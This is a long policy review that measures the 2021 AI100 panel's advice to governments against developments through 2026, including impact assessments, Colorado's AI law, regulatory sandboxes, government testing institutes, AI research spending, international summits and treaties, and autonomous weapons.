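The panel compared AI impact assessments to environmental impact assessments, which a 1970 law introduced in the United States. Before a federal agency builds a dam, for example, it must study the likely effects, consider alternatives, publish a draft and respond to public comments. This process makes the likely harm public while opponents can still object and the agency can still change the design, but the law doesn't forbid the agency from building a harmful dam.

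An AI assessment could help with inflexible rules, because the law only has to require a study of each new system, not predict what the system will be. Its weakness is that the organisation that wants to use the system usually writes the study. If nobody outside the organisation sees a draft, the assessment lacks much of what makes environmental assessments work.

The EU AI Act requires a "fundamental rights impact assessment" from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. These organizations must describe who could be affected, what could go wrong, who will supervise the system and what they will do if harm occurs. They report the results to a regulator, with no public comment period. An ordinary private employer that uses a CV-sorting program does not have to write an assessment, although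 the program counts as high-risk. The requirement is due to take effect in December 2027 with the other rules for high-risk uses.

In March 2024, the White House budget office issued a memorandum requiring US federal agencies to assess their own riskier uses of AI by December or stop using those systems, with some exceptions. The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 but kept the requirement for what it calls "high-impact" AI, and gave agencies another year to comply. The requirement has lasted better than most of Biden's AI policy, perhaps because it applies to government departments and costs companies little.

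Colorado tried to impose the same duty on private companies. Its AI Act of 2024 required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination, and required annual impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked the legislature to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators could not agree on changes in 2025 and instead postponed the start to June 2026 (Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026)).

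Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the law in court, and the US Department of Justice joined the case. A federal court suspended enforcement in April 2026, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026). On 14 May Polis signed a replacement that follows, almost word for word, a proposal from a working group he had set up (Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*).

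The new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that companies will still have to disclose their use of AI in important decisions and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. The panel worried that rules become rigid once codified, but Colorado's legislators rewrote the original law before it applied to any company. The annual assessments therefore never began, and there is no evidence of whether they would have worked.

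### Test sites and simulations

The panel's example of real-world testing was the FAA's programme of drone test sites, where operators fly under supervision and send data and incident reports to the agency. The FAA chose the first six sites in December 2013. The panel wrote that the programme had been "running successfully for several years", but the US Government Accountability Office had reported in January 2020 that the FAA could make better use of it. The FAA first proposed general rules for flying drones beyond the operator's sight, one of the main things the industry wanted, in August 2025, more than eleven years after it chose the first sites. The programme may have improved those rules.

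For simulation, the panel cited *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), a study of tax policy. It uses a small artificial economy in which software workers collect wood and stone, trade, and build houses for money. The workers differ in skill, and each learns by trial and error to earn more for less effort. A software planner learns to set the tax rate for each income bracket. In the main experiment, it is trained to maximise equality multiplied by productivity, so it gains little from making everyone equally poor. The workers and the planner learn at the same time because workers change their behaviour when taxes change. Some workers learned to avoid tax by shifting income from one period to another.

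In simulations with software workers, the planner's taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16 percent over the Saez framework, a leading formula from economics. The planner chose higher top rates and larger subsidies for low earners. Zheng and colleagues then tested a learned policy on people who played the game online for money. With these players, the trade-off was only about as good as under the Saez formula, but the policy did better on a measure that gives more weight to the poor.

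A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), calls itself a "proof of concept" and advises against using its simulated policies in actual policymaking. The panel wrote that such simulations test proposals "before deployment", but no government appears to have deployed a tax designed this way. *TaxAgent* (2025) replaced the planner with a language model and again reported better results than the Saez formula in simulation.

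### Sandboxes and government testing institutes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product under adapted rules while the regulator watches. Britain's financial regulator opened an early one in 2016, and the country's medicines regulator started one for medical AI in 2024. The EU AI Act, as adopted, gave every member state until August 2026 to have at least one running. Under the Act, a participating company that follows the regulator's guidance in good faith is safe from fines under the Act but remains liable for any damage it causes.

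Regulatory sandboxes admit few companies at a time, and those companies volunteer. Regulators will therefore learn most about developers who are willing to be supervised, and those developers may not be the ones who cause problems.

The UK and the US also set up institutes to test the most advanced models. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It tests whether models can help with chemical or biological weapons or cyberattacks, how well they act on their own, and how easily users can get around their safeguards. The US announced its own institute, within NIST, the same month. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release.

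Neither institute began with legal power to demand a model or block its release. Both depend on agreements with companies, which can refuse or offer less time than the testers want. The EU's AI Office has more formal power because it can order a company to cooperate.

Both governments changed the institutes' names and remits in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, with more emphasis on crime and national security and a statement that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. It kept its work on cyber and biological risks, and gained a larger role in assessing foreign models and opposing foreign regulation that it considers burdensome to American companies. An institute without a statute is easy to redirect, which helps it keep up with the technology but also makes it easy for each new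 government to change its priorities.

### Whether the lag became shorter

Governments adopted testing most readily, perhaps because it requires little of companies. The impact assessment requirements that remain apply mainly to government itself. Regulatory markets exist only in partial versions that are not yet operating.

Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these methods shortens the time between a new technology and a suitable rule. The testing institutes can tell a government about a dangerous ability before a model goes on sale, but officials or legislators still have to act on the finding. The time saved by the FDA's change plans is easier to see, because each planned update avoids a new application. But the plans speed up changes to the product rather than to the rules, which took the agency years to write.

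Utah is the most encouraging case. In July 2024, the state opened an AI policy office that can grant companies temporary relief from rules while it studies their products. The office studied mental-health chatbots first. In March 2025, eight months after the office opened, Utah enacted a law that requires these chatbots to disclose that they are not human and restricts what their makers can do with users' data. The subject was narrow and the legislature was willing, so the office may deserve only part of the credit.

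## Public spending, international cooperation and autonomous weapons

The AI100 panel's clearest request to governments was for more staff and money, which testing institutes and regulators need. The panel was more cautious about diplomacy and weapons, and mostly described disagreements between states. Those disagreements have sharpened since 2021.

### Public money for AI

AI100 put US government spending on unclassified AI research and development at about $1.5 billion in 2020, and Chinese government spending at an estimated $9.4 billion in 2018. These figures do not support a reliable comparison, because they cover different years, the American figure leaves out classified work, and the source cited for China has "Provisional Findings" in its title.

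The panel named no spending target, but it cited the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which recommended in 2021 that Congress double civilian AI research funding every year, to reach $32 billion in fiscal 2026. Congress fell far short of this. The AI Index put civilian agencies' AI research budgets at $1.7 billion in fiscal 2022 and $1.8 billion in 2023. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators was still calling for $32 billion a year.

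A different measure shows much faster growth. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of the latest AI Index, counts federal awards with AI-related content. These are the yearly amounts, in billions of dollars, with those for 2020 and 2022 worked out from its running totals:

| Type of US federal award | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants, mostly for research | 0.69 | 3.35 | 5.05 |
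| Contracts | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Other transaction agreements (flexible deals, often for prototypes) | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Total | 1.24 | 4.00 | 5.86 |

Grants grew sevenfold in four years, while contracts grew by about half. These figures count awards, not research budgets, so the difference between the 2024 total and the panel's $1.5 billion does not measure an increase. Some of the growth probably comes from scientists in other fields taking up AI. A grant for a cancer study that uses machine learning may be included, though it adds little to research on AI itself.

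Stanford HAI reports European figures separately because European governments often publish the maximum value of a long-term purchasing agreement rather than what they spent, and comparable data on grants is missing. The European Commission has said it invests about €1 billion a year in AI through its research and digital programmes. There is no official total for China to compare with the 2018 estimate.

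Private funding is still far larger than federal funding. The AI Index reported $23.6 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2020 and $109.1 billion in 2024, each about 19 times that year's federal awards. The two figures come from different editions of the Index, so the ratios are only roughly comparable. The figures also count mainly money raised by younger companies, whereas Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $200 billion of their own money on buildings and equipment in 2024, much of it for AI.

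Governments have been more willing to subsidise infrastructure. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for semiconductor factories, China launched a 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) AI investment fund in January 2025, and the EU announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres in February 2025. Some support costs taxpayers little, such as the federal land and faster permits that a US order of January 2025 offered to data centre developers. None of this is research spending, and it mostly helps companies do more of what they already do, whereas the panel wanted public money for subjects that industry neglects.

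Regulators received the least public money. Britain's package of more than £100 million for AI, announced in February 2024, included nearly £90 million for research hubs and £10 million to prepare regulators. That split and the small size of the EU's model evaluation team, which has 36 people, suggest that governments followed the panel's advice on research far more than its advice on regulation.

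A government can also spend more on AI while funding less research overall. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American university science, by 57 percent while protecting AI. Congress rejected a cut of that size. It would have raised AI's share of the foundation's budget while taking money from other disciplines, although the panel had asked for research that crosses disciplines.

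The panel also wanted governments to support school standards that prepare children for a world full of AI. An American executive order of April 2025 created a White House task force and a national student competition, and gave priority to teacher training within existing grant programmes. It set no school standards, because in the United States the states set them. Beijing's city government has required schools to teach at least eight hours of AI a year since autumn 2025. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and the European Commission published a draft framework for AI literacy in May 2025, and the OECD plans to test AI literacy in its 2029 survey of 15-year-olds.

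South Korea instead tried teaching with AI, introducing AI textbooks in March 2025. After teachers and parents complained, its parliament took away the textbooks' official status that August.

### The international bodies the panel named

In 2021 the panel pointed to three promising efforts. The OECD's AI Policy Observatory, a public database of national policies, still operates, and OECD members updated their AI Principles in 2024. The Global Partnership on AI, which the panel described as a G7 initiative, merged with the OECD's own AI work in July 2024. Neither has ever had the power to impose requirements on members.

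The third was the US–EU Trade and Technology Council, which first met in the month the panel published its report. It produced a joint roadmap on measuring AI risk and a shared list of definitions, held its sixth ministerial meeting in April 2024, and then went dormant. The EU and the United States now meet through Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips and minerals, which the EU joined in June 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, count 24 signatories to the group's declaration, which is also non-binding. Pax Silica is about supply chains, whereas the council's stated concerns had included human rights and the misuse of technology.

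### Summits, institutes and a treaty

Governments have created a good deal of new machinery since 2021, most of it voluntary:

| Arrangement | Are the US and China both in it? | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits, 2023–2026 | Both attended, but did not always sign | Nothing; the declarations are political statements |
| Network of government testing institutes | US only | Nothing; members compare methods and run joint tests |
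| Council of Europe convention | US signed; China did not | States that ratify must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public bodies use AI |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Both are UN members | Nothing; the panel reports and governments discuss |

The summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The emphasis changed over time, as reflected in the meetings' names, from the "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley to the "AI Action Summit" in Paris in February 2025 and the "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi a year later. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but its safety commitments were weaker.

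The testing institutes have spread to more countries, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), and ten governments formed a network of them in 2024. Cooperation between them depends on goodwill, even among close allies. When Washington asked American companies to withhold new models from Britain's institute, Britain had no treaty to invoke. *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026), citing a Reuters story, reports that Washington dropped the request in October 2026.

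The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed at once. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them Council members. It requires states to offer people a remedy when AI violates their rights, but it has large gaps. States may choose how to deal with private companies, the treaty does not cover national defence, and no court or regulator can fine a government that does not comply.

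The UN's effort is wider and weaker. In August 2025, a General Assembly resolution created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence and a yearly Global Dialogue. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel's members. The panel's first report, *Preliminary Report*, came out in July 2026 and describes AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, as "a governance step change". Tanner and colleagues write that the co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, deliberately made no policy recommendations because they feared politicising the evidence.

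All 193 member states could take part in the first Dialogue, in Geneva that month. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A government with almost no share of the technology may worry more about access than about control, and the scientific panel found that the United States and China hold about 90 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in May 2027.

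China is meanwhile building its own organisation. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters planned for Shanghai. A few weeks earlier, the United States and 34 other countries had signed a statement in favour of AI growth. The AI100 panel had hoped that coordination "could help ease tensions" between countries competing for dominance in AI. Each group may coordinate its own members well, but the panel was worried about tension between the two countries leading these groups, China and the United States.

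### Why autonomous weapons are hard to define

The panel defined lethal autonomous weapon systems as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles in automatic mode meets this definition, and dozens of countries have operated such weapons for decades. Banning every weapon that meets the definition would therefore outlaw a widely accepted defence.

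A narrow definition, by contrast, can leave out the systems that worry most people. China has said that it supports a ban, but the panel pointed out in a note that China's definition would have this effect. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, China listed being impossible to stop once started as one of the essential features of such a weapon. Few armed forces would want a weapon like that, so most would lose nothing by giving it up.

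Many governments now favour a two-part approach, which avoids the need for one perfect definition. It would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully, for example because their effects are unpredictable, and regulate the others by limiting their targets, the area they cover or how long they operate. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended a similar approach in May 2021, along with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

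The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, so one objection is enough to block a decision. When the panel wrote, the main opponents of a ban were the United States, Russia and NATO countries, which generally held that the existing laws of war were sufficient. In 2023 the members told their expert group to draft elements of a possible agreement, which did not have to be a treaty, and to report to the convention's review conference, scheduled for November 2026.

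Supporters of a ban also went to the General Assembly, where a resolution needs only a majority to pass. In December 2023 it voted 152 to 4 for a resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons and asking the Secretary-General, António Guterres, for a report. Russia and India voted against, and the United States voted in favour. In 2025 more than 150 countries again supported a resolution on the subject, but the United States joined Russia in opposing it. Assembly resolutions on weapons are not binding. Guterres had set 2026 as the target for a binding treaty, and in July of that year he was still calling for controls.

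### American policy, and the panel member behind some of it

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

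In February 2023 the United States also launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 countries have endorsed it. They say they will test military AI, train the people who use it and make sure they can switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration isn't binding, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed it.

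Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania political scientist who served on the 2021 panel, is connected to both documents. He joined the Pentagon in 2022 and led the office responsible for its policy on autonomous weapons. He also directed Perry World House, the university's global affairs centre. The centre's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (2025) claims that the declaration "emerged out of conversations" from the centre's own research, though the centre has reason to claim some credit. As with Gillian Hadfield and regulatory markets, this is evidence of a panel member's influence rather than the report's.

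### Military AI in use

The panel was right that armed forces would use more AI in training, logistics and surveillance, but it did not list choosing whom and what to attack, which has proved the most controversial use.

In the war in Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can complete an attack by themselves after an operator picks the target, even if jamming cuts the radio link in the last few hundred metres. In April 2024, an investigation by the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender in Gaza that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on some targets before approving a strike. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence.

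Neither example clearly meets the panel's definition of an autonomous weapon, because a person chose or approved the target. The UN talks could therefore produce the treaty they seek without covering a system like the one +972 described. An officer with 20 seconds to check a computer's suggestion adds little judgment, but the check would count as human control under a treaty limited to weapons that select targets without a human.

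The panel also advised governments to build the technical expertise to make military AI safe and reliable. The American record is mixed. The Pentagon opened a central AI office in 2022. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that independently tests new weapons to 46 people, about half its previous size. Trump's June 2026 memorandum proposed a reserve of AI specialists from private companies, but hiring people who can build AI does not make up for losing weapons testers.

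### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon relies on private companies for the most capable models. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic then sought assurances that the armed forces would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems.

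Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon held that the law, not a supplier, should limit what the armed forces do. That argument has some merit, because voters can remove a government but not a company's management. However, most of the specific American limits on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite without Congress. The Pentagon would have found it harder to change a promise in a contract on its own.

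In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

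Trump's June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Tanner and colleagues report that it orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The 2021 panel had assumed that governments would set safety standards for military AI and would struggle to find the expertise. It did not consider that a supplier might want stricter limits than the government.

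### The 2026 panel's answer

AI100 published its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, on 10 November 2026. Its conclusions about governments are much gloomier than those in the 2021 report. According to the key findings that Smith reproduces, AI governance is "fragmented and increasingly framed in terms of national security", with little agreement among states about what direction it should take. The 2021 panel had listed new international initiatives largely as signs of progress.

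The new panel was harsher about their results. Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), citing the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri, says the panel criticised the declarations from international meetings for having no legal force and found that discussion had moved from safety to economic benefits. This is a fair description of the summits, but the Council of Europe convention does have legal force for countries that ratify it.

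The 2026 panel concluded that military AI had gone from "a hypothetical point of speculation to a transformative force in active conflicts". Its description of current conflicts fits the evidence from Ukraine and Gaza, but calling military AI hypothetical before then is unfair to the 2021 panel, which had described automatic weapons already in service. The 2026 report also found that the public has had little say in how companies develop and deploy AI, a subject that the 2021 answer on governments hardly touched.

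The two panels differ most over the United States and China. The 2021 panel thought coordination might reduce the rivalry between them. By 2026, according to Kommersant, the panel believed that rules for AI's risks depend on the two countries cooperating, but doubted that they would follow any, because both see AI as a contest they must win.

The U.S. and Chinese governments have reached at least one narrow agreement. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement included no means of checking compliance, but it concerned the most dangerous military use of AI. AI was expected to come up again when Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, according to PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026). The article's full headline adds that each country sees the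 other as the problem.
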